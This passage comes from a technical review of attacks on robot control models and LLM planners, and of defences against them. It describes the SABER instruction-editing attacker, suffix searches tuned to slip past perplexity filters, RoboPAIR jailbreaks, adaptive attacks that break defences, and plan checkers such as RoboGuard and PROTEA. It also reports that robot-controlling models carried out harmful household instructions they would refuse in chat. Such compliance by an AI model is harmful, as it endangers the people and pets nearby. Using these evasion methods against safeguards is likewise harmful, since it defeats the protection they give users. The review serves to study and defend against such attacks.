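Many of these edits change the request. If "red" becomes "blue", a robot that picks up the blue object has followed its instruction. An instruction to move "the object" may not identify which one. Loosening the position words probably changes the meaning least, and it did the least harm. Yan and colleagues found that attacks on the Spatial suite succeeded more often when the edited instruction was less similar to the original.

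### SABER

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit instructions. The model first uses one tool to see which words or characters it could change, then another to make the change it chooses. It can alter characters, insert whole clauses, or replace, add or remove words. It may use the tools up to four times and change at most 200 characters.

The attacker first learned from examples written by GPT-5 mini, then improved through GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that also trained the attacker in the renamed-puzzle study. Its reward was

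R = R_O − λP,

where R_O measures the harm done, P grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. Wu, Shi and colleagues trained three separate attackers, which aimed to make the robot fail, take longer or break more safety constraints.

All three attackers trained against π0.5 on seven tasks from each suite. The tests covered the remaining three tasks and six models: π0.5, π0, GR00T-N1.5, X-VLA, InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA. The last two produce intermediate reasoning before they act. The results show that the edits transfer to models the attackers had not trained against.

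The first attacker lowered average task success from 93.9% to 73.3%, a 20.6-point drop that Wu, Shi and colleagues call the attack success rate. The table breaks the drop down by suite and gives the average length of a run without edits.

| Suite | Clean success | Edited success | Drop in points | Clean run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 8.9 | 127 steps |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 149 steps |
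| Goal | 100% | 51.1% | 48.9 | 104 steps |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 15.5 | 355 steps |

Each model ran five episodes on each of three tasks per suite, so each model's result in a suite is based on 15 episodes, and one episode is worth 6.7 points. In nine of the 24 combinations of model and suite, the model failed at most one more episode with the edits than without them. For example, GR00T-N1.5's drop of 6.7 points in the Spatial suite is one episode and could easily be chance.

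The averages over all six models are more reliable. The robots completed 338 of 360 episodes with clean instructions and 264 with edited ones, a larger drop than chance alone would produce. The Goal suite accounted for 44 of the 74 lost episodes, but that result depends on just three tasks, so one instruction that is unusually easy to break could affect a third of the Goal episodes.

### What SABER was compared with

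Wu, Shi and colleagues did not test random edits as a control. They compared their attacker, SABER, with GPT-5 mini, which used the same tools but had not been trained to attack. On π0.5, SABER lowered the success rate by 16.7 percentage points and GPT-5 mini by 14.5, a difference of little more than one episode in 60. The training mostly made the edits smaller. Across the three objectives, SABER changed an average of 76 characters and GPT-5 mini changed 169. A version of SABER that skipped the worked examples lowered the success rate by 8.7 points.

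The tests by Zhan and colleagues are the closest substitute for a random control. In the Goal suite, π0.5 completed 97.2% of tasks with the original instructions and 94.8% with the words shuffled. When each word had a 20% chance of being replaced by a placeholder, it completed 89.6% of tasks, and when the chance was 40%, it completed 67.6%.

SABER cut π0.5's success in the same suite from 100% to 53.3%, with edits averaging about ten characters. A typical instruction, "Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet", has 41 characters, so the edits amount to about a quarter of its length. Random changes of that size would probably have lowered success less. This comparison is rough because Zhan and colleagues used all ten tasks, while Wu, Shi and colleagues used three.

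The other two attackers made much larger edits. The one meant to lengthen runs changed 122 characters on average, about three times the length of the wine-bottle instruction.

### Longer runs and more violations

These edits lengthened runs by 55% on average, from 184 to 282 steps. Failures may account for some of the increase, because a robot that never finishes keeps moving until time runs out. In the Goal suite, the average rose from 104 to 263 steps. If failed runs continued to a limit of, say, 520 steps and successful runs took no longer than before, a 38% failure rate would explain the whole increase. Wu, Shi and colleagues do not report how many of these runs failed, so it is unclear whether the edits also slowed successful runs.

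The third attacker raised constraint violations by 33%, from an average of 618 per run to 823. The count includes collisions, joint-limit violations, excessive force and abnormally large movements. A clean run has more than three violations per step, so many of them must be routine, and a longer run will have more of them. The increase was concentrated in the Goal suite, where violations rose to 2.6 times the clean number, while in the Object suite they did not rise.

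In one case, InternVLA-M1 in the Spatial suite, the average number of violations per run fell from 476 with clean instructions to 130 with edited ones. The edits may have kept the robot from reaching the objects, leaving it little to collide with. A violation count is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

### Why the Goal suite lost so much

Wu, Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between suites to planning. They describe Goal and Long as planning-heavy, and Spatial and Object as mainly tests of perception and of matching words to objects. On this account, a damaged instruction does more harm when the task requires more planning.

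The lengths of the runs are evidence against this. Long tasks take 355 steps and have several stages, so they should lose the most, but they lost only a third as much as Goal tasks, which are the shortest.

Another explanation is that in some suites the robot can tell from the scene what to do. If a scene always appears with the same task in training, the robot can learn to do that task whatever the instruction says, so editing the instruction has little effect. *LangForce* (2026) points out that several Goal tasks, by contrast, share the same scene, so the image does not reveal which one the user wants.

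Zhan and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. They also adapted π0.5 so that the difference between its outputs with and without an instruction guides its actions, and this version's training probably included blank instructions. The last column shows how much SABER's edits reduced the success of the ordinary π0.5.

| Suite | π0.5, original instruction | π0.5, blank | Adapted π0.5, blank | Drop under SABER, in points |
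|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.4% | 65.0% | 87.0% | 6.7 |
| Object | 98.4% | 51.8% | 99.4% | 0.0 |
| Goal | 97.2% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 46.7 |
| Long | 89.6% | 72.0% | 84.8% | 13.3 |

The adapted model completed nearly every Object task without being told what to do. In the Goal suite, both versions completed about one task in ten, roughly what a robot would achieve by always doing the same one of ten tasks. This fits the scene account well and explains why a text edit can reduce success the most in Goal.

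This explanation does not account for all the results. A blank instruction hurt the ordinary π0.5's performance far more in Object than in Long, but SABER hurt performance more in Long. SABER's effects in Object and Long differed by only two episodes, so that difference may be chance.

SABER's tools include swapping attributes and inserting new objectives, and Wu, Shi and colleagues ran no label check. In a Goal scene, changing the name of the destination can turn one valid task into another, and a robot that obeys the new instruction then counts as a failure. Some of the 48.9 points may also come from robots correctly following the edited instruction. To find out how many, researchers would have to check whether the robot completed the task that the edited instruction describes.

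### LIBERO-Plus and the test of whether robots use their instructions

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models. The table gives the average drop in task success, calculated from their results for each model.

| What changed | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 |
| Robot's starting position | 60 |
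| Sensor noise | 40 |
| Layout of objects | 30 |
| Lighting | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 |
| Background textures | 23 |

Some rewordings were mild, such as "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove". Others replaced object names with roundabout descriptions, such as "flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. The ranking depends partly on how strong Fei and colleagues made each change, as with the comparison of text and image edits on VIMA.

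The effect also varies widely between models. Rewording lowered OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points, the largest drop among the ten models, but lowered the score of its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, by only 15.6. VLA-Fool tested only OpenVLA, so the failure rates it reports probably don't predict those of newer models well.

Fei and colleagues considered three possible reasons why rewording the instruction did so little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance. The model might understand language well, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction. They doubted the keyword explanation because replacing the keywords with descriptions also did little harm.

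To decide between the other two, they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success barely changed in the Object suite and fell substantially only in the Long suite. They then changed the target, for example by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the robot had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually did the original task instead.

Rewording instructions in the Object suite has little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, at least partly because the model ignores the words. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same pattern in vision-language-action models (VLAs) more generally. When given a different but feasible instruction in a familiar scene, they often perform the task they learned there instead.

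### Robustness or inattention

A robot can score highly after an edit that preserves the instruction's meaning either because it understood both versions or because it ignored both. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so the success rate does not show which happened.

To tell whether a robot understands its instructions or ignores them, researchers can keep the scene the same and request a different task that is possible there. A robot that understands its instructions should switch tasks after the new request but keep doing the same task after a rewording. A robot that ignores its instructions also passes the rewording test, but it fails this one. Low sensitivity to edits is therefore a good sign only if the model has also been shown to switch tasks.

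For the same reason, wording tests are most informative when the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. Zhan and colleagues reworded the Goal instructions. Simple substitutions, such as "move" for "put", hardly affected π0.5, which completed 95.0% of tasks. It completed 68.6% when the instruction mentioned irrelevant objects, such as drawers that could be open or closed, and 30.4% when descriptions replaced the names of objects, so that the wine bottle became a container for "grape-based drinks". The older π0 completed 91.4%, 42.4% and 7.4% on the same three tests. Most of the losses from the last two kinds of rewording are far larger than the 25-point average in LIBERO-Plus, which also includes suites where a robot can succeed without reading the instruction.

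Inattention is only part of the explanation, though. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene and went to the place where the original task's object belonged.

The other three, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, did respond to the new instruction, but they usually went to where the requested object had been during training, even if something else was now there. These models have memorised a location for each object's name. When Zhang and colleagues moved the object without changing the instruction, π0.5 reached it in only 42 of 200 episodes.

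π0.5 could nevertheless locate the moved object in the image. Zhang and colleagues showed this by blocking parts of the network. One route passes from the instruction through the image to the movement, and another passes directly from the instruction to the movement. On a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

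This may help to explain why π0.5 can tolerate shuffled words but go to the wrong place after a small misspelling. Shuffling leaves the destination's name intact, so the model can still recall the right place. A misspelling breaks the name into unfamiliar tokens, and an attacker can search for fragments that happen to make the model recall another place. Zhang and colleagues did not test misspellings, so the link to the redirection attacks is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that those attacks act through the destination word.

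## Defences that clean the prompt or retrain the model

A misspelt word in an instruction can send a robot to the wrong place. Engineers can either correct the instruction before the model reads it or train the model to cope with the error. Researchers developed the best-known prompt-cleaning methods to protect chatbots from jailbreaks and tested them only on chatbots. Refusing a garbled request is usually the right response for a chatbot, but a robot that refuses one stays safe without doing what its user needs.

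### Rejecting improbable text

A perplexity filter measures how badly a language model predicts a text and rejects the text if the score is too high. For a prompt of n tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is

s = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives a typical token of ordinary English a probability of 1 in 20, the score is about 3. If it gives each token of a garbled suffix 1 in 8,000, the suffix scores about 9.

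A filter that averages scores over the whole prompt can miss a short suffix when the prompt is long. If ordinary tokens score 3 and garbled ones score 9, a prompt with 60 ordinary tokens and a 20-token garbled suffix averages 4.5. If a list of objects brings the ordinary part to 400 tokens, the average falls to 3.3. A better filter also scores the prompt in short windows, because the windows inside the suffix would still score 9.

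Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions on GCG suffixes, using ten-token windows for the windowed version. They set the threshold at the highest score of any harmful request without a suffix. The filters caught practically every suffix on all five chatbots. The whole-prompt version also rejected 6% of ordinary requests, and the windowed version rejected 9%. For one model, the windowed version rejected 16%.

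Planners' prompts would probably trigger more false alarms, because they contain coordinates, sensor readings and object codes that are hard to predict. Fluent edits can go undetected. No sensible threshold would reject an ordinary sentence like "Switch on the hot plate", yet that wording made π0.5 fail almost every time.

### Rewriting the prompt

In the paraphrase defence, a second language model rewrites the prompt, and the main model sees only the new version. The rewriter usually keeps the meaning of the request and drops a meaningless attack suffix. When Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, attack success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Guanaco, another open chatbot, it fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without a suffix.

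Rewriting the prompt lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally GPT-3.5 answered the request instead of rewriting it, so the main model received an answer as its prompt. A planner would need a more careful rewriter, because losing one detail can change the task. The test also limited rewritten prompts to 100 tokens, which would cut off many household object lists.

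Synonyms are meaningful words, so the rewriter won't necessarily remove them. It may replace "hot plate" with "stove", but it may equally replace "stove" with "hot plate" and introduce the problem it was meant to fix.

Jain and colleagues also tried a milder defence that leaves the text unchanged but makes the tokenizer randomly split words into more pieces, so the model's input resembles a prompt full of typos. This lowered attack success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but Vicuna also gave worse answers to ordinary requests.

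### Changing many copies and voting

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, start from the observation that optimised suffixes break easily. The search fits a suffix to exact tokens, so a few wrong characters usually destroy its effect. With some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%. The defence, a form of random smoothing, does the following:

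1. Make N copies of the whole prompt.
2. Change a share q of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Collect the model's response to every copy.
4. Judge each response with a yes-or-no test of whether the model complied with a harmful request.
5. Take the majority verdict and return one of the responses that agree with it.

Let α be the chance that the model gives the right response to one changed copy. If the copies are independent and N is odd, the majority is right with probability

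Σ_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N} C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^{N−t},

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Suppose a driving model should answer "stop", but a garbled suffix makes it answer "go". If random changes break the suffix in 80% of copies, a majority vote over five copies gives "stop" about 94% of the time. If a fluent rewording causes the error instead, scattered typos rarely restore the original phrase, so perhaps only 40% of copies give the right answer. The vote is then right only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

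The results on chatbots fit this account. With more than six copies, one kind of random change reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The defence was less effective against PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a language model writes fluent prompts. PAIR's success rate halved on Vicuna and GPT-4 but fell 29-fold on GPT-3.5. Across four models, voting blocked 60% of PAIR's successful attacks and a perplexity filter blocked 32%.

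Random changes also hurt performance on prompts that contain no attack. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Vicuna's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama 2's fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. PIQA is the closest of these tests to household planning, and a similar loss at every step of a long task would compound.

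To avoid the loss, Robey and colleagues also tried answering the original prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak. As printed, this rule would return the harmful answer exactly when the random changes had broken the suffix, so the experiment probably followed a different rule.

The amount of noise is also hard to set for short instructions. "Switch on the stove" has 19 characters, so a 5% rate, rounded down to whole characters, changes none of them, and a 10% rate changes one. The attacked Llama 2 prompts in the study averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix.

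*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the meaning. This should work better against synonyms, because some rewrites of "hot plate" may contain "stove". The tests covered three jailbreak methods and three language models, but no planners.

### Why a vote over plans is harder

A yes-or-no answer has only two possible values, so five answers always produce a majority. Five plans may all be correct and all different.

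Voting on each step separately can combine good plans into a bad one. Suppose a robot has to put away three cups, and the left drawer has room for two of them while the right drawer has room for all three. The model writes three plans, all valid:

| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | left | left | right |
| Plan B | left | right | left |
| Plan C | right | left | left |
| Majority at each step | left | left | left |

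The combined plan puts three cups in a drawer that holds two.

Robey and colleagues avoid this problem by returning one complete response, which is possible only because they vote on whether each response complies. For a planner, the equivalent test is whether the plan reaches the goal. An engineer with a program that checks this can use the first plan that passes, without a vote.

Voting is also harder to apply to models that control robots directly, because their outputs are movements. If the robot could use either of two cups, the model may reach for the left one with half the copies of the instruction and the right one with the other half, and the average movement ends between them. Voting also multiplies the computation. π0.5 reads its instruction about 21 times in a typical Goal task, so ten copies would require about 210 runs of the model.

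### Restoring a robot's instructions

A language model can try to restore the prompt to the wording that the robot learned, rather than paraphrase it arbitrarily. This is similar to restoring the original names in a renamed puzzle before planning. Wu and colleagues tested this method on VIMA in the 2024 version of their study, using the simple manipulation task at the easiest level.

A GPT-based agent received 30 examples, each showing an original instruction and its four edited versions. It then received a new edited instruction and tried to reconstruct the original, and VIMA carried out the reconstructed instruction. The table gives VIMA's success rates over 150 scenarios without the agent and 50 with it.

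| Instruction | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Reordered | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Elaborated | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| Attribute synonyms | 66.7% | 88.0% |
| Object synonyms | 66.7% | 86.0% |

The average over the four edits rose from 69% to 89%, so the agent recovered about two thirds of the loss. Wu and colleagues report the remaining decrease as 7.0%, but their figures average 9 points. With 50 scenarios, the differences between the four edits could easily be due to chance.

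The test was easy because the examples came from the same four kinds of edit that the agent had to undo, and the benchmark's instructions follow a fixed pattern with a small vocabulary. Thirty examples show that pattern clearly, so the agent mainly had to fill in two object descriptions. The instructions a robot gets in a real home do not come from a fixed list. It is also unclear whether the agent processed the unedited instructions, so the 98.0% does not establish that it leaves correct instructions unchanged.

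Still, this is direct evidence that cleaning the prompt can help a robot handle fluent rewordings. It worked because the agent, unlike a general paraphraser, had information about which wording the robot needed.

### Training for the same action

Retraining requires access to the model's weights. For chatbots, training on optimised suffixes is also slow, because producing one can take hours. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on harmful prompts that people had written, but optimised suffixes still succeeded about 95% of the time.

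Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, retrain robot models on cheap edits from a fixed list. Their main test uses π0, which produces a movement by starting from random numbers and shifting them step by step towards a suitable action. In training, let A be the recorded action, ε the random starting point and τ a number between 0 and 1. The network v sees the mixture A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε together with the observation o, which contains the images and the instruction. It has to predict u = ε − A, the difference between the starting point and the action. The ordinary loss is

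L_clean = ‖v(A_τ, o) − u‖².

The new training adds the same loss for an altered observation ω(o), such as one with a reworded instruction or a noisy image:

L_in = ‖v(A_τ, ω(o)) − u‖².

The target u is the same in both, so training penalises the network if an edit changes the action. A third term, L_out, adds small worst-case errors to the recorded actions.

At each training step, a program chooses a kind of alteration, favouring those that have recently raised the loss most and adding a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The highway search used the same kind of rule to pick the next prompt change.

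The table gives success rates on LIBERO, including two reduced versions of the method.

| Instruction | π0 | Full method | Without action errors | Alterations chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.0% | 95.5% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Words replaced | 78.7% | 91.3% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Sentence restructured | 84.7% | 93.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| Distracting or garbled text | 79.2% | 80.2% | 72.2% | 56.7% |

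The full method recovers most of the performance lost to the first two kinds of edit, but lowers performance on unedited instructions by half a point. It barely helps with distracting text, which in the printed example includes a vague opening remark and a misspelt "bowl".

The reduced versions make the explanation less certain. The model handled edited instructions slightly worse than the original π0 when it was trained to give the same action for edited inputs but no errors were added to the actions. Guo and colleagues argue that robustness to altered inputs and robustness to action errors support each other. That may be true, but it is odd that training on edited inputs alone did not help with edited instructions. Several training runs of each version would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

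The pattern also changed on OpenVLA. The success rate rose only from 57.7% to 58.7% for prompts with replaced words, but from 59.1% to 76.1% for prompts with restructured sentences and from 49.3% to 64.5% for those with distracting text.

Guo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on four tasks. They produced the instruction errors by running speech with dialect, unusual word order or irrelevant remarks through a speech recogniser. Over all types of disturbance, including those to images and movements, the retrained model beat π0 by 65.6 percentage points when both had 25 demonstrations per task. On one task with 100 demonstrations, the gap shrank to 30 points (95% against 65%), so more ordinary data also helped but did not close the gap. The study did not test any unseen kind of text edit. Its main example of an unseen disturbance is a push on the robot, where success rose from 37.1%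 to 40.8%.

### Training on graded corruption

*STRONG-VLA* trains a model in two stages, on the argument that clean and corrupted inputs have conflicting effects on training. In the first stage, the model trains on corrupted instructions and then on corrupted images, with the severity rising in three phases. For text, severity is the amount of corrupted or inserted material divided by the length of the original instruction, so adding five junk tokens to a ten-token instruction gives 0.5. In the second stage, the model trains briefly on clean data at a tenth of the learning rate to recover any precision it has lost.

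The table gives success rates on LIBERO before and after this training.

| Instruction | In training? | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | yes | 70.3 → 69.3 | 96.5 → 95.8 | 89.8 → 92.5 |
| Injected commands | yes | 50.2 → 68.3 | 1.5 → 80.8 | 50.5 → 88.8 |
| Garbled text and symbols | yes | 45.3 → 67.9 | 91.4 → 95.9 | 58.6 → 89.2 |
| Slight changes of wording | no | 59.8 → 64.1 | 90.0 → 90.6 | 89.8 → 90.4 |
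| Irrelevant or repeated text | no | 34.9 → 50.3 | 33.0 → 76.5 | 25.8 → 42.2 |

(One passage describes the injected commands as held out of training, but the training schedule and the results treat them as seen.)

Performance on clean instructions drops only slightly. The percentages are consistent with 400 runs per cell, and with that many runs, all three changes in the first row could be due to chance.

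The largest gains are against injected commands and junk text. Slight changes of wording, such as "into" for "in" or "basket container" for "basket", did little harm even without a defence, so there was little to improve. The study didn't test harder synonyms such as "hot plate", so it provides almost no evidence about the fluent edits that hurt robots' performance most in the studies covered earlier.

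The models improved on irrelevant text without being trained on it, but unevenly. When a description of a bin and other unrelated objects came before the instruction, π0's success rate rose from 3% to 23% after the training, and OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 2% to 64%.

Most of the benefit comes from including corrupted inputs in the training data. On OpenVLA, the average over seen text edits rose from 47.1% to 65.6% after training on a simple mixture of clean and corrupted data, and to 68.1% with the two stages. For unseen text edits, the figures were 44.9%, 52.7% and 55.8%.

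*STRONG-VLA* also reports beating the method of Guo and colleagues on distracting text, with 88.3% against 80.2% on π0. The comparison is doubtful because the figures for that method were probably copied from Guo and colleagues' paper, which they match to the decimal. The two papers also seem to change the prompt differently. *STRONG-VLA* adds one fixed remark before the instruction, while the example in the earlier paper also garbles a word in the instruction.

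A small test on a real robot arm gave mixed results. On one task, junk text or an injected command reduced the original OpenVLA-OFT to 0 successes in 10, while the retrained model succeeded 10 times in 10. On the other task, with the same two edits, the original succeeded 1 time in 10 and the retrained model 2 times. Success with clean prompts on that task fell from 8 to 6 after retraining.

Rewarding a model for the same action under many wordings could also teach it to ignore the instruction. Neither study tests for this by asking for a different task in the same scene.

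### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use. A defence that stops older suffixes may fail against an attacker who takes it into account. The table shows which of these defences were tested against adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Study | Tested on | Attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Jain and colleagues | chatbots | yes, the filter weakened the attack |
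| Paraphrasing | Jain and colleagues | chatbots | yes, one successful demonstration |
| Random token splitting | Jain and colleagues | chatbots | yes, but a weak attack |
| Copies and voting | Robey and colleagues | chatbots | yes, the attack did no better |
| Restored instructions | Wu and colleagues | simulated robot arm | no |
| Same-action training | Guo and colleagues | simulated and real arms | no |
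| Graded corruption | *STRONG-VLA* | simulated and real arms | no |

To get past the perplexity filter, Jain and colleagues made the suffix search minimise a mixture of two losses,

L = (1 − w) L_target + w L_perplexity,

so that the suffix had to be both effective and fluent. With w at 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Any larger w made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, raising attack success from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windows from 17% to 32%.

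An attacker who wants to redirect a planner can get through more easily with a plain command, which is already fluent and often works as well as a suffix.

Jain and colleagues attacked the paraphrasing defence by searching for a prompt that would make the paraphrasing model output a chosen garbled string. The model reproduced all ten tokens of the string. The attacker needed the model's weights, so the attack would be harder if the defender kept the model secret.

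Smoothing is harder to attack with GCG because the random changes and the vote have no usable gradient. Robey and colleagues built a stand-in that adds noise to tokens instead of characters, optimised suffixes against it and tried them on the real defence. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence about other attackers, because the stand-in may not match the real defence closely and attacks written in fluent text don't depend on exact characters.

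Later work gives reason for caution about these defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods that ranged from automated search to human testers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) says the success rates in that work were above 90%, and cites another study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight injection defences. It adds that a detector that scores better on a fixed set of attacks is usually no harder to evade.

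All these tests concern chatbots and injected text, so they provide little evidence about accidental typos, where nobody is adapting to the defence. For robots, the obvious next test is to run a search like SABER against a retrained model. Until someone does, the simulation gains are evidence of protection against the listed kinds of edit, but not against an attacker.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One defence, ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can also check a plan before the robot carries it out, though a bad plan is much harder to recognise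 than a known secret.

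## Checking the plan before it is carried out

Prompt cleaning and retraining are meant to stop edits to the prompt from misleading the planner. A plan check tests the planner's output before the robot moves, in case an edit has misled the planner anyway. It can catch a bad plan without recognising the typo or suffix that caused it.

A separate check makes sense partly because models controlling a robot often carry out harmful instructions that they would refuse in text. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), models refused 73% of harmful requests made in text, but only 18–25% when they were controlling a robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small arm on three household tasks that could hurt a child or a pet, and it refused in none of 15 trials. When Grover then showed it the starting camera images and asked whether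 it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless counterparts. Grover did not test altered wording.

### RoboGuard: from general rules to constraints

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RoboGuard. An engineer first writes a few general rules, such as "avoid hazardous areas", and lists the actions the robot can take. While the robot runs, a language model applies each rule to the robot's world model, a graph of the places and objects its sensors have found. This language model never sees the user's prompt, so nobody can mislead it through the prompt.

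Suppose the world model contains a spill in hallway 2. The language model might then write the constraint

G ¬goto(hallway_2),

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". This is temporal logic with the "always" operator that household scoring by Li and colleagues lacked. RoboGuard joins the constraints from all the rules into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, which holds only if every constraint does.

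In the second stage, ordinary code turns the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The spill constraint needs only two states, "constraint kept" and "constraint broken". The code feeds the plan into the automaton one action at a time. The plan "go to the kitchen, go to hallway 2, go to the study" reaches "constraint broken" at the second action, so RoboGuard rejects it.

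Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the safety formula, φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed. They also describe the result as following the user's plan as far as safety allows, but the algorithm they print returns the original plan if it passes and otherwise returns only the safety formula. If that formula is "never enter hallway 2", a robot can satisfy it by standing still.

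The proof also doesn't show that φ_safe contains the right constraints. The remaining failures came from choosing these constraints, for example when the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

### How well RoboGuard works

Ravichandran and colleagues tested a wheeled robot on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each worded in ten ways and run in three simulated environments. RoboPAIR, a jailbreak method that rewrites a request until the robot complies, led to unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see the constraints and the world model, the rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%. In a separate comparison, removing the language model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe behaviour from 4.3% to 12.8%.

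The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks, in simulation and in a physical test. Those tasks were mostly finding or inspecting things, so they are a weak test of false alarms. Even if RoboGuard blocked one harmless task in five, all ten would pass about 11% of the time.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, was less favourable to RoboGuard. It compared six safety checks in a household simulator with 300 unsafe instructions and five attacks. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82% of the unsafe cases. Some of those plans would not have worked anyway, so the rate of actual harm is a fairer measure. That rate fell from 47.7% without a check to 23.9% with RoboGuard.

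RoboGuard cannot have caused all of that drop, because it intervened in 18% of cases and the harm rate fell by 24 percentage points. Differences between runs or in how the planner ran may account for the rest. The setting probably also contributed to the poorer result, because a household robot with 17 skills can cause harm in many more ways than one that mainly drives around and looks at things.

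### PROTEA: a language model as judge

Writing rules takes expert knowledge, and a new home may need new ones. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, instead ask a language model whether a plan is malicious. Their method, also called PROTEA, targets two difficulties. A home contains many irrelevant objects, and the steps that cause harm may be far apart in a long plan. It works like this:

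1. Remove from the description of the home every object that the plan does not involve.
2. Show the judge the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far.
3. If the judge calls the action malicious, stop.
4. Otherwise, have a second model call update the state of the objects, and go on to the next action.

To test it, Altaweel and colleagues built a dataset called HarmPlan from 750 ordinary household plans. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours, such as throwing away a phone, and inserted them into the plans. The harmful steps are consecutive in easy cases, separated by two to four ordinary steps in medium cases, and separated by five or more in hard cases. They ran the altered plans in a simulator to confirm that a robot could carry them out.

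The table compares PROTEA with a simple judge that receives the whole plan and all the objects at once. Recall is the share of malicious plans that a judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged plans that are malicious.

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
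| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 78.7% | chart only | chart only |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | chart only | chart only |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | chart only | chart only |

PROTEA caught substantially more malicious plans with the three weaker judges, especially in hard cases, but with the three stronger ones it caught no more and raised many more false alarms. A judge that sees one action at a time tends to treat harmless actions as malicious. It flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, and for switching on a light after switching off another.

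Precision depends on the share of malicious plans in the test, so it makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in a home. If half of HarmPlan's plans were malicious, Grok-3-mini's figures would mean it flagged about 7% of harmless plans when it saw the whole plan and 43% under PROTEA. If one plan in 1,000 in a home were malicious, the household would get about 73 false alarms for each real one, even at the 7% rate.

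### A safe plan for the wrong goal

Suppose a user wants the novel put on the hall table, and a misspelling leads the planner to fetch the cookbook. RoboGuard would accept the plan because carrying a cookbook to a table breaks no safety rule, and PROTEA's judge would have no grounds to reject it either. Neither check uses the user's instruction, so altered text does not affect them, but they also cannot detect that the planner chose the wrong book.

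The table shows what different checks would do with that plan and with two other bad ones.

| The plan is compared with | Takes a book from a closed cabinet | Leaves a book on the stairs | Fetches the cookbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| preconditions of each action | stops it | passes it | passes it |
| safety rules | may pass it | stops it, if a rule covers stairs | passes it |
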